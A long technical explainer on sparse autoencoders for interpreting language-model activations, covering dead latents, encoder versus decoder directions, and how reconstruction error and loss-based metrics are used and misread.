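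They trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, then ran it on 40 million passages. From each passage they took the activation vectors of 250 tokens and shuffled them, so that each training batch covered many texts. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents and trained on just over 8 billion of these vectors, without repeating any. More data made the latents seem sharper and easier to interpret.

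Before turning to autoencoders, the Anthropic researchers tried to avoid superposition by training language models with very sparse neuron activity, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has a single on-or-off neuron and the text contains four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training for next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. This persuaded the researchers to leave the model as it was and decompose its activations afterwards.

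*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reports trying several classic dictionary-learning methods but uses a sparse autoencoder, which it calls a weak algorithm. One reason is that the encoder computes a code in one step, so it can process billions of activation vectors. Finding features that occur in very few texts requires a large dataset.

The other reason for using a simple encoder is that a stronger solver might recover features that the model itself can't use. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, and a language model certainly doesn't do it when it processes its own activations. An encoder made of a linear map and a ReLU is very similar to an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features from superposition.

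This is a reason for caution about strong solvers, but Bricken and colleagues reported no test of whether these solvers find features the model cannot use. The encoder's similarity to an MLP layer also doesn't guarantee that the model uses everything the encoder reads. In their one-layer model, no later MLP layer reads the activations, so the encoder's ReLU can apply a threshold where the model has no corresponding step. Showing that the model uses a latent's direction takes a separate experiment.

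### Dead latents and resampling

A latent is dead when its pre-activation is negative on every input. ReLU then has an output and slope of zero, so the latent's encoder weights and bias get no gradient. Its decoder direction gets no gradient either, because it is always multiplied by zero. The latent cannot recover on its own, but it still takes up memory and computation.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024, Templeton, Batson and Henighan blamed the L1 penalty for dead latents. A latent's decoder direction is not useful at first, so activating the latent adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, and training pushes its value down. If the value reaches zero on all inputs before the direction improves, the latent is dead. Bricken and colleagues found that high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training runs also affected how many latents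 died.

Dead latents were a severe problem when Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on MLP activations. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active often enough to be scored. The surviving latents could be fewer than the neurons, in which case the dictionary was no longer overcomplete. Using separate matrices for the encoder and decoder kept more latents alive.

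Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents, giving them new weights during training. They did this after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of the million training steps. Each time, they selected the latents that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They then measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of the input's loss.

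The researchers rescaled the chosen input to length 1 and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. They pointed the encoder direction the same way, gave it a fifth of the average length of live latents' encoder directions, and reset the encoder bias to zero. The latent therefore started out aligned with an input that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, but it activated only weakly, which limited the disruption to other latents. The researchers also cleared Adam's running averages for all the weights they had changed.

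This resampling worked better than doing nothing or restarting the latents with ordinary random weights. It still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training fail. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents that the researchers studied most closely, 168 were inactive on all 100 million test tokens. Another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million, and almost none of these were interpretable.

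Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found that more than half of his latents belonged to a group with almost identical encoder directions but different decoder directions. Templeton and colleagues explained this as another effect of the L1 penalty. Some neurons are weakly active across the whole dataset, so subtracting b_dec leaves a nearly constant number in their positions. An encoder direction with weights of the opposite sign in those positions lowers the latent's pre-activation on every input, just as a more negative bias would. Latents that never developed a useful decoder direction all moved this way, so their shared encoder direction was a result of training and not a feature of the language model.

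Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 reported that more than half the latents in very large autoencoders could still die despite resampling. The same update proposed "ghost grads", an extra loss term that passes the dead latents through an exponential instead of ReLU. The exponential always has a positive slope, so the dead latents receive a gradient, and the extra term trains them to predict the error that the live latents leave. This often removed dead latents completely but roughly doubled the computation. A month later, Anthropic said that first experiments on larger models had shown little difference.

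By April 2024 Anthropic used neither technique, because fewer than 1 per cent of latents were dead at the end of training. Besides the new penalty, the researchers initialised each encoder direction as a copy of its decoder direction and raised λ from zero over the first 5 per cent of training. The gradual increase gives latents time to learn useful directions before the full penalty applies, although Anthropic did not measure its effect separately.

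### One entry of the code: Arabic script

One of the 4,096 latents responds to text in Arabic script, which is used to write Persian and Urdu as well as Arabic. Bricken and colleagues studied it closely partly because it is easy to check. Arabic characters occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so the researchers could estimate whether a token belonged to Arabic script from its characters alone.

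Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active, a more than 600-fold increase. The share is only 25 per cent when the latent is barely active but 98 per cent when its value is above 5, so a small non-zero entry in the code is much weaker evidence of Arabic script than a large one.

The latent also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent was active. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the latent usually activates only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's value and the researchers' measure of Arabic script was 0.74, which reflects both false positives and misses.

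No single neuron is equivalent to the latent. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent's responds to text in a mixture of non-English languages, only a small part of it in Arabic script. The latent's decoder direction has sizeable entries for at least 27 neurons. A researcher looking only at individual neurons would probably have missed the latent.

To find out whether the model uses this direction, Bricken and colleagues subtracted the latent's contribution from the MLP activations throughout a text and ran the rest of the model. In the passages they examined, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, and its predictions improved only for punctuation that other scripts also use. They also held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". In such experiments, the generated text matched their interpretation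 of the latent. The autoencoder was trained only on the activations, not on their effects on the output, so these results are independent evidence for the interpretation.

The researchers then trained a second language model on the same data from a different random starting point, and trained a separate autoencoder on it. One of the new latents had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic-script latent across about 41 million tokens. The median correlation between a latent and its best match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The two models shared an architecture and a dataset, so the comparison shows that the result is repeatable under the same conditions, but not that very different models would learn the same directions.

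The Arabic-script latent is a favourable case, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. For a broader comparison, one of them scored a random selection of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Scores ran up to 14, with higher scores for explanations that were specific and fit both the inputs and the effects on the output. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

A latent can also look meaningful because of patterns in the text, even if the model has learned nothing. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Such latents are so easy to describe that when a language model scored latents from their activations alone, the scrambled model got a higher median score than the trained one.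 The human scorer, who also considered effects on the output, preferred the trained model's latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found broadly similar quality metrics for random and trained models across several model sizes and layers. Removing the Arabic-script latent's contribution damages the model's predictions, and this damage is therefore stronger evidence that the model has learned something than the inputs that activate the latent.

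## Why the encoder and decoder directions of a latent differ

The two groups that published in 2023 disagreed about whether a latent needs one direction or two. Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights, using one matrix as the encoder and its transpose as the decoder, so each latent had the same encoder and decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues left the weights untied, so training could set the two directions independently. Later releases such as *Gemma Scope* also use separate matrices.

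### The case for one direction and the case for two

Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder matrices because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same, or nearly the same, as the direction that defines it. Tying also halves the memory needed for the matrices and gives each latent a single learned direction. In their tests, tying did not reduce performance on the residual stream, but it reduced performance somewhat on MLP activations, where untied matrices also kept more latents alive.

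Bricken and colleagues found that the encoder directions of their trained autoencoders differed systematically from the decoder directions. When latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were further apart. Their example was a group of latents for base64, a format that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One latent activates on single digits in such strings and another on other characters, but both predict much the same next tokens, so their decoder directions are close. The larger angle between their encoder directions helps the autoencoder distinguish the digits from the other characters.

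This was an observation about trained autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues did not publish a controlled comparison of tied and untied weights.

### Detecting one feature when another overlaps with it

In a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda described the encoder direction as detecting a feature with as little interference as possible from similar ones. He described the decoder direction as representing what the feature contributes to the activation, whatever other features are present.

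Two overlapping features in a plane show why one direction can't do both jobs. Let their directions be

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). A tied encoder reads along d₁ and gets 0.6, so latent 1 activates although feature 1 is absent. The encoder direction e₁ = (1, −0.75) avoids this:

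e₁ · d₁ = 1

e₁ · d₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

Latent 1 now has the right value however strong feature 2 is. The cosine similarity between e₁ and d₁ is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The decoder still has to use d₁, because one unit of feature 1 adds (1, 0) to the activation.

By the same reasoning, e₂ = (0, 1.25) responds to feature 2 but not to feature 1. For the input 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8), these two encoder directions give the code (2, 1), and the decoder rebuilds the input exactly. The tied encoder gives the code (2.6, 2.2), which the decoder maps to (3.92, 1.76).

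A bias of −0.6 on the tied encoder would also keep latent 1 off when feature 2 is present alone at strength 1. But it would lower the latent's value by 0.6 whenever feature 1 is present alone, and the latent would still turn on if feature 2 were stronger.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give the general form. If the columns of D are the decoder directions of the active latents, and these directions are linearly independent, the ideal encoder directions are the columns of D(DᵀD)⁻¹. For two unit directions with a dot product of ρ, this becomes

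e₁ = (d₁ − ρd₂)/(1 − ρ²)

The formula subtracts the component of d₁ along d₂, then rescales the result so that one unit of feature 1 still gives latent 1 a value of 1. The cosine similarity between e₁ and d₁ is √(1 − ρ²), so the two directions coincide only when d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal.

The encoder direction e₁ avoids interference from feature 2, but its length is 1.25, so random noise in the activation disturbs latent 1 about 25 per cent more than it would along d₁. The ideal direction also depends on which other features are present. If a third feature has the direction (0, 1), reading along e₁ gives −0.75 for it. ReLU sets this to zero when feature 3 is present alone, but when features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, latent 1 drops to 0.25. Ignoring feature 3 would require the encoder direction (1, 0), which again picks up 0.6 from feature 2. A fixed encoder for an overcomplete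 dictionary therefore always has to compromise between these sources of error.

### What tied weights do to the dictionary

If a latent has only one direction, changing how it reads the activation also changes what it adds to the reconstruction. Training can then reduce interference by moving the decoder directions of different latents apart. For two latents that are active on the same input, Costa and Tolooshams calculated how one small training step of size η changes the dot product ρ between their directions:

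change in ρ ≈ −2ηρ‖z₁d₁ − z₂d₂‖²

The change has the opposite sign to ρ, so the directions move towards a right angle. The result holds for tied weights without biases, with directions of length 1 and both latents still active after the step. This effect does not occur between latents that are never active together, and their directions can keep overlapping.

Costa and Tolooshams then trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, with a target of 40 active latents per token. They started from tied weights without biases and tried three changes separately: adding an encoder bias, letting the encoder directions vary in length, and untying the weights. They did this for four kinds of autoencoder with different gates or training objectives.

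With tied weights and no bias, latents that were often and strongly active together had decoder directions that were nearly perpendicular or slightly opposed. With untied weights, many pairs of such latents had clearly overlapping decoder directions, but the dot product between one latent's encoder direction and the other's decoder direction was still near zero, as it is for e₁ and d₂ in the example. This held for all four kinds of autoencoder.

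Overlap between decoder directions accounted for a large part of the reconstruction's squared length. If d₁ and d₂ are unit vectors with inner product ρ, the squared length of z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ is z₁² + z₂² + 2ρz₁z₂, where the last term comes from overlap. If z₁ and z₂ are both 1 and ρ is 0.6, this term supplies 1.2 of the total of 3.2. Costa and Tolooshams found that the overlap terms in the untied autoencoders added up to roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the reconstruction's average squared length when their signs were ignored, and to about 15 to 25 per cent when positive and negative terms could cancel.

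Adding a bias to the tied autoencoders only partly fixed the problem. The learned biases closely matched the average interference that each latent received while it was active, but a constant can't cancel interference that varies. In the example, if feature 2 is present at strength 1 in half the cases where feature 1 is present, the average interference is 0.3. The matching bias of −0.3 is wrong every time, because the actual interference is either 0 or 0.6.

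A tied autoencoder may therefore learn directions that are closer to perpendicular than the studied model's features are. Costa and Tolooshams compared learned dictionaries with each other, not with known features, so their experiment doesn't show which are more accurate.

### Why the two directions often start out equal

Many untied autoencoders begin training with each encoder direction as a copy of its latent's decoder direction. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Anthropic's June 2024 update describes this initialization as one of the OpenAI team's two key tools against dead latents. The other is an extra loss that trains inactive latents on the remaining reconstruction error. Anthropic used the same initialization when it replicated the OpenAI results.

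Starting with equal encoder and decoder directions helps in the first training steps. Bricken and colleagues had started from random weights, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04. A latent that starts this way adds a vector unrelated to the inputs that activate it, so the L1 penalty can easily make it stop activating before it becomes useful. If the two directions are equal and the biases are zero, the latent activates when the input has a positive component along its decoder direction and adds a vector in that direction, so it can reduce the error from the start.

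Training then separates the directions. Write r for the remaining error x − x̂. When latent i is active under an L1 penalty, one step of plain gradient descent on the usual loss changes its directions in proportion to

encoder direction: (2dᵢ · r − λ)(x − b_dec)

decoder direction: 2zᵢr

Training updates move the encoder direction towards or away from the centred input, and the decoder direction towards the input minus its reconstruction. Nothing in these updates keeps the two directions equal.

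*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes eight training runs in which the encoder starts from random values and the decoder starts as the encoder's transpose, rescaled to unit length. At the recorded checkpoints, at most 3 of the 16,384 latents in any run were dead. The runs also used an extra loss for dead latents, so the starting point alone may not explain why so few were dead.

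### How far apart the directions end up

In his 2023 replication, Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, an angle of 60 degrees. He took this as evidence against tying them. In the two-feature example, the features would need a dot product of about 0.87 to produce this angle, but a latent that overlaps with many others can have the same angle with smaller overlaps.

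Nanda also examined how each decoder direction was spread over the neurons of the MLP layer. About 4 per cent of the directions were well explained by a single neuron, and another 4 per cent by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92 per cent were spread over many neurons, so looking at a few neurons is rarely enough to identify what a latent adds.

Avoiding interference does not explain every low cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. In Nanda's replication, a large group of latents shared an encoder direction but not a decoder direction. Each was active on fewer than one token in 10,000, yet on one input 95 per cent of them activated at once. The same encoder direction appeared when he trained with a different random seed, which suggested to him that it reflected something real in the language model. But when he trained an autoencoder to be perpendicular to that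 direction, another cluster of rare latents formed around a new one.

Under the update rule above, an L1 penalty could produce such a cluster. If a latent does not help the reconstruction, dᵢ · r is close to zero, and the penalty moves its encoder direction away from every input that activates it. The encoder directions of useless latents that activate on similar inputs therefore move the same way. Their decoder directions depend on the reconstruction errors on the few inputs that activate each latent, so there is no reason to expect them to be similar.

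In more recent autoencoders, the alignment between a latent's encoder and decoder directions varies widely. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in most layers of the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. Averages were much lower in Llama Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. The two collections differ in both the studied model and the autoencoders, so the comparison does not show which causes the gap. Initialization may also matter, since encoder and decoder directions that start as copies of each other may stay closer than those that start at random.

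### Which direction to use

| Task | Direction |
|---|---|
| Detecting a feature | Encoder direction, together with the bias and the gate |
| Steering, which pushes the model's activation towards a feature | Decoder direction |
| Ablation, which removes a latent's contribution | Encoder direction to compute the latent's value, decoder direction to subtract the contribution |
| Finding which output tokens a latent promotes | Decoder direction |

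Adding a feature's encoder direction instead of its decoder direction to strengthen it can also suppress other features. In the two-feature example, adding d₁ to the activation raises the pre-activation of latent 1 by 1 and leaves that of latent 2 unchanged. Adding e₁ instead raises the pre-activation of latent 1 by about 1.56 and lowers that of latent 2 by about 0.94.

To estimate a latent's effect on the output, researchers multiply its decoder direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the model's final activation vector into a score for every token. This leaves out anything later layers do with the direction. For one latent in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the highest-scoring tokens include "ice", "frozen" and "refrigeration". Liu and Deng also multiplied encoder directions by the embeddings, the vectors that represent the model's input tokens, to find the tokens that activate a latent.

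In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of latents with a coherent set of top tokens depended on whether their encoder or decoder directions were used. The criteria for coherence were similar spelling, similar embeddings and scores concentrated on a few tokens. Using encoder directions, many latents in the first layers had coherent sets, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Using decoder directions, almost none did in the early layers and more than half did in the last. A researcher who looked only at decoder directions would therefore miss most of the early latents that recognise particular tokens.

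Liu and Deng then tested the predictions from the decoder directions by switching off latents that had passed and measuring the change in the score of each latent's top token. For comparison, they switched off a latent that had failed, at the same position in the same text, whose decoder direction had almost the same length. The latent that had passed caused the larger change in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. Switching off a latent removes only what it adds to the activation, so this experiment does not test what the encoder direction detects.

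The choice of direction also matters when researchers compare latents from different autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares decoder directions because this takes little compute and reflects what the latents add to the reconstruction. For two GPT-2 autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 latents, cosine similarities above 0.5 between decoder directions explained 87 per cent of the variation in how similarly the latents activated. However, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even if the reconstruction is perfect. Two latents that always activate together can have perpendicular decoder directions, and Nanda's rare latents came close to this.

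## Why the reconstruction serves as a check on the codes

As Gao and colleagues stress in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers want an autoencoder's latents, not its reconstructions. The reconstruction only copies an activation vector they already have, but it matters because it limits what the encoder can leave out of the code.

### What reconstruction requires of the code

The decoder receives only the code, so two activation vectors with the same code get the same reconstruction. If an encoder gives (2, 0) and (0, 2) the same code, the best shared reconstruction is the midpoint (1, 1), which leaves a squared error of 2 for each vector. In general, the two squared errors add up to at least half the squared distance between the vectors. Training on reconstruction error therefore penalises an encoder for ignoring differences between activations, most heavily when the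 differences are large.

The reconstruction loss constrains only the sum of the latents' contributions, so two latents can each add something that the activation does not contain, as long as these additions cancel. The loss therefore does not guarantee that every feature in the code is also present in the activation, although He et al. write that it does. Low error shows that the code keeps most of the activation's content, but not that the latents divide this content the way the studied model does.

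### Exact copies that find no features

Low error is not enough, because the autoencoder with 2d latents that merely copies the neurons has zero error. Its encoder outputs the lists ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its decoder subtracts the second from the first. For x = (2, −3, 0.5), the lists are (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 3, 0), and their difference is x.

This autoencoder has the standard form. It is overcomplete, its latent values are never negative, and its decoder directions have length 1. But if a neuron is polysemantic, so are its two latents. A sparsity requirement rules out this solution when most of the numbers in x are non-zero. A vector of 512 non-zero numbers would need 512 active latents, far more than the 80 or 160 that He and colleagues aimed for.

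In principle, even low error and sparsity together don't guarantee a useful code. Gao and colleagues describe an autoencoder with infinitely many latents, only one of which is active at a time. Its decoder directions cover the space so densely that one always points exactly along the input, and the latent's value supplies the length. The error is zero and L0 is 1, but the code doesn't show what activations with different directions have in common. Real dictionaries are far too small for this, but the example explains why Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare the errors of autoencoders of different sizes. A larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach, whether or not its latents are better.

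A small dictionary can also reconstruct perfectly with the wrong directions, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves for a simple case. Suppose every activation is a multiple of one unit vector v, so x = av. Take a unit vector u perpendicular to v and define two decoder directions:

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If a is positive and both latents have the value a/(2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is av. Two more latents with the opposite directions cover negative values of a. This works for any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, so infinitely many autoencoders have zero reconstruction error.

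With cos θ = 0.1, both decoder directions are about 84 degrees away from v, the only direction in the data, and both latents have the value 5a. An autoencoder that uses a different perpendicular vector in place of u can have directions almost at right angles to these and still reconstruct all the data. An L1 penalty would favour a single latent along v, whose value is a, over two latents whose values add up to 10a. A gate that keeps the k largest latents does not favour either solution if k is at least 2.

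Activations vary in many directions, but a single direction can dominate the error measure. If one direction held 99 per cent of the variance, an autoencoder that captured only that direction would explain 99 per cent of the variance and miss all the other directions.

On artificial data with known features, researchers can see directly when an autoencoder reconstructs its input without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that when L0 is too low, an autoencoder with wrong directions can reconstruct better than one with the correct directions.

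### Four signals instead of one metric

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working. They first tried an information-based measure, reasoning that the best decomposition minimises the total information in the autoencoder and the data. The measure did not generally match their judgement of which latents were interpretable, or the sparsity of the codes. Some autoencoders with hundreds of active latents per input scored better than sparser ones, because their reconstruction error was lower.

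They ended up relying on four signals:

- whether the latents seemed interpretable when a person inspected them;
- how many latents were alive, and on what share of tokens they were active;
- how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the activations;
- how well the method worked on toy models with known features.

Some of these signals can reveal problems that others miss. For example, the copying autoencoder reconstructs x perfectly, but if the numbers in x are positive as often as negative, each latent is active on half of all tokens, which would look suspicious. All four signals also need interpretation. Bricken and colleagues sometimes saw latents that made no sense at first but turned out to have a clear meaning, and they did not fully understand what the distribution of activity across latents should look like.

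Gao and colleagues likewise used several measures, only one of which depends on the reconstruction. It measures how much worse the language model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The others test whether single latents can predict the labels in 61 classification datasets, whether simple token patterns describe when a latent is active, and whether removing a latent affects only a few output tokens.

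The measures generally improved as the researchers added latents to the dictionary. Raising L0, the number of latents active at once, improved results on the classification and removal tests, but token patterns then described the latents less well. No single value of L0 was therefore best on all of these tests.

### Loss recovered

Squared error weights errors in every direction equally, but the studied model may be sensitive to errors in some directions and barely affected by errors in others. Bricken and colleagues therefore also use the model's loss to measure how much of the layer's function the latents explain. A language model's loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next.

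Loss recovered compares three runs of the studied model on the same text. One run leaves the model unchanged, another sets the layer's activation to zero, and a third replaces the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The score is

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

If the original loss is 3.0, zeroing the activations raises it to 5.0, and using the reconstruction gives 3.2, then the score is (5.0 − 3.2)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 90 per cent. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 per cent, and one that raises the loss as much as zeroing does scores 0.

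The score depends heavily on how much zeroing raises the loss. If zeroing had raised the loss to 13.0 instead of 5.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 98 per cent. This is a serious problem for the residual stream, because zeroing it removes everything earlier layers have passed on. Even a poor reconstruction can then get a high score.

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. It scored 98.2 per cent on loss recovered. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

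Researchers get this figure by measuring the loss with the reconstruction in place and estimating how much compute a comparable model needs to reach it. This method does not depend on the effect of zeroing, but it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that family of models. Language models improve slowly as compute grows, so even a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in compute. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the autoencoder missed 90 per cent of GPT-4's features.

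Another weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the probability of the correct next token. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and two wrong tokens 0.7 and 0.1. If the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the wrong tokens, the loss stays the same even though the most probable token has changed. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full sets of probabilities. It is zero when they are identical and about 1.17 in this example.

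Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, preferred KL divergence for this reason. A commenter on the post questioned whether an autoencoder should have to preserve every probability, since some differences between wrong tokens may be noise not worth explaining. The commenter agreed that researchers might still want to explain cases where the model is confidently wrong.

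### Ablation keeps the unexplained remainder

Many experiments on single latents never put the reconstruction into the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation as the reconstruction plus an error term:

x = x̂ + ε

To ablate latent i, researchers subtract its contribution from the original activation:

x − zᵢdᵢ = (x̂ − zᵢdᵢ) + ε

Researchers can keep the error term ε when they ablate a latent, so that the activation changes only by that latent's contribution, zᵢdᵢ. If they instead replaced the activation with the reconstruction without that latent, x̂ − zᵢdᵢ, they would also remove ε and could not tell which removal caused a change in the output.

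For example, let x = (2, 1), with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), no bias and a code of (1.4, 1). The reconstruction is (2, 0.8), so the error ε is (0, 0.2). Subtracting 1.4d₁ from x gives (0.6, 1), which still includes ε. Subtracting it from the reconstruction instead gives (0.6, 0.8), without ε. Steering can also preserve ε by adding a multiple of dᵢ to x.

An autoencoder with a large reconstruction error can therefore still be useful for testing a single latent, as long as the latent's value is accurate. If a feature has a strength of 2 but shrinkage lowers the latent's value to 1.6, ablating the latent leaves a fifth of the feature in place.

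A small reconstruction error does not guarantee a meaningful ablation either. In the example with cos θ = 0.1, two latents together reproduce av exactly, but subtracting one latent's contribution changes the activation by a vector five times as long as the activation itself. Most of this change is along u, a direction absent from the data.

Keeping the error term ε in the model also does not explain it. If a property of the activation lies entirely in ε, no latent represents it and ablating latents cannot remove it. Researchers therefore need to know what ε contains before they can claim that a set of latents is complete.

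### Are the errors worse than noise?

If reconstruction errors were like random noise, they should disturb the studied model about as much as random changes of the same size. Gurnee tested this on autoencoders that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Each autoencoder had 32 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. On 2 million tokens, Gurnee replaced the activations in one layer at a time with their reconstructions and measured the KL divergence from the model's original predictions. He then repeated the test, replacing each activation with a random vector that was as far from it as its reconstruction was.

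The reconstructions caused between 2.2 and 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer. Rescaling the vectors to rule out shrinkage did not remove the gap. When Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, the reconstructions still did more than twice as much damage to the prediction at that token, so errors building up across many tokens do not explain the gap either.

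The size of the effect varied a lot from token to token. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each, many were about as harmful as expected and many were much worse. He found no relationship between the size of the effect and how common the token was. For autoencoders trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. He had expected a smaller effect there because replacing an attention output changes only one layer's contribution, while replacing the residual stream changes the combined output of all earlier layers.

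Gurnee thought the results suggested that the autoencoders make systematic errors, so that lowering the squared error further might not make the reconstructions more faithful to the model. One commenter thought the results might instead be tentative evidence in the autoencoders' favour. The commenter argued that in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to nearly all the directions that later layers read, so it has little effect on them. But if an autoencoder has found the model's true directions and gives some latents slightly wrong values, its errors lie along the directions that those layers read. Gurnee found the argument plausible but pointed out that the damage should then be consistently high, whereas he saw it vary widely.

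In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reran the comparison with more realistic random changes. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so Gurnee's random vectors mostly pointed in directions where real activations hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two real activations from other texts, scaled it to the length of the reconstruction error, and added it to the original activation. If activations are sums of features, such a difference is also a combination of features. Lee and Heimersheim also tried differences between artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

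Both kinds of change raised the KL divergence about as much as the reconstruction errors did, although the match varied considerably between layers. In layer 6, the match was close for autoencoders with a range of L0 values. Most of the gap therefore came from the choice of random vectors. The reconstructions still disturbed the model about as much as equally large changes towards realistic activations, so the errors are not harmless.

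Lee and Heimersheim also showed that such comparisons can easily go wrong. An earlier test moved each activation towards another one, which removes part of the original activation as well as adding something new. This changed the output more than adding a difference between two unrelated activations did. Lee and Heimersheim connected this result with Anthropic's earlier finding that removing a latent's contribution affects a model much more than doubling it. A large ablation effect may therefore partly reflect the model's general sensitivity to losing part of its activation.

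The size of an error can be a poor guide to its effect on the model. End-to-end autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities, generally have a large squared error but a low KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the error vectors of these autoencoders, the KL divergence stayed low until the vectors reached a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer were about 82 apart on average.

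### What the error term contains

Adding latents should reduce any error that comes from features the dictionary is too small to include, but some error may remain however many latents are added. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of increasingly large autoencoders, the fit was much better if they assumed that part of the error never disappears. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, which a sparse code cannot capture efficiently.

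In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the reconstruction error from the activation with linear regression. They used autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activation vectors and tested them on the rest.

A feature missing from the dictionary would leave an error that is easy to predict linearly from the input x. If the feature's direction w is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other active features, the feature's strength is roughly the dot product w · x. The missing contribution is then about (w · x)w, which is a linear function of x. An error caused by the gate switching on the wrong latents would usually be harder to predict linearly.

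The regressions explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, and 70 to 95 per cent of the variance of its squared length in most layers. The reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short. To check that the regression was not just undoing this shrinkage, Engels and colleagues compared the predicted error with the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.5, but it would have been close to 1 if shrinkage were the whole explanation.

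In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, but the rest stayed about the same at a fixed L0. Larger autoencoders also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues extrapolated from the available sizes and concluded that adding more latents may never remove the unpredictable part. In some other layers, however, that part did fall slightly, and allowing more latents to be active also reduced it.

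To find out whether the predictable and unpredictable parts of one autoencoder's error differ in kind, researchers trained a new autoencoder on each part. The unpredictable part was harder to reconstruct, with 59 per cent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part. The latents learned from the unpredictable part also scored about 5 percentage points lower when a language model tried to predict their activity from written descriptions. These results are consistent with the unpredictable part containing fewer features that the original autoencoder missed, but the differences are modest and come from only one original autoencoder.

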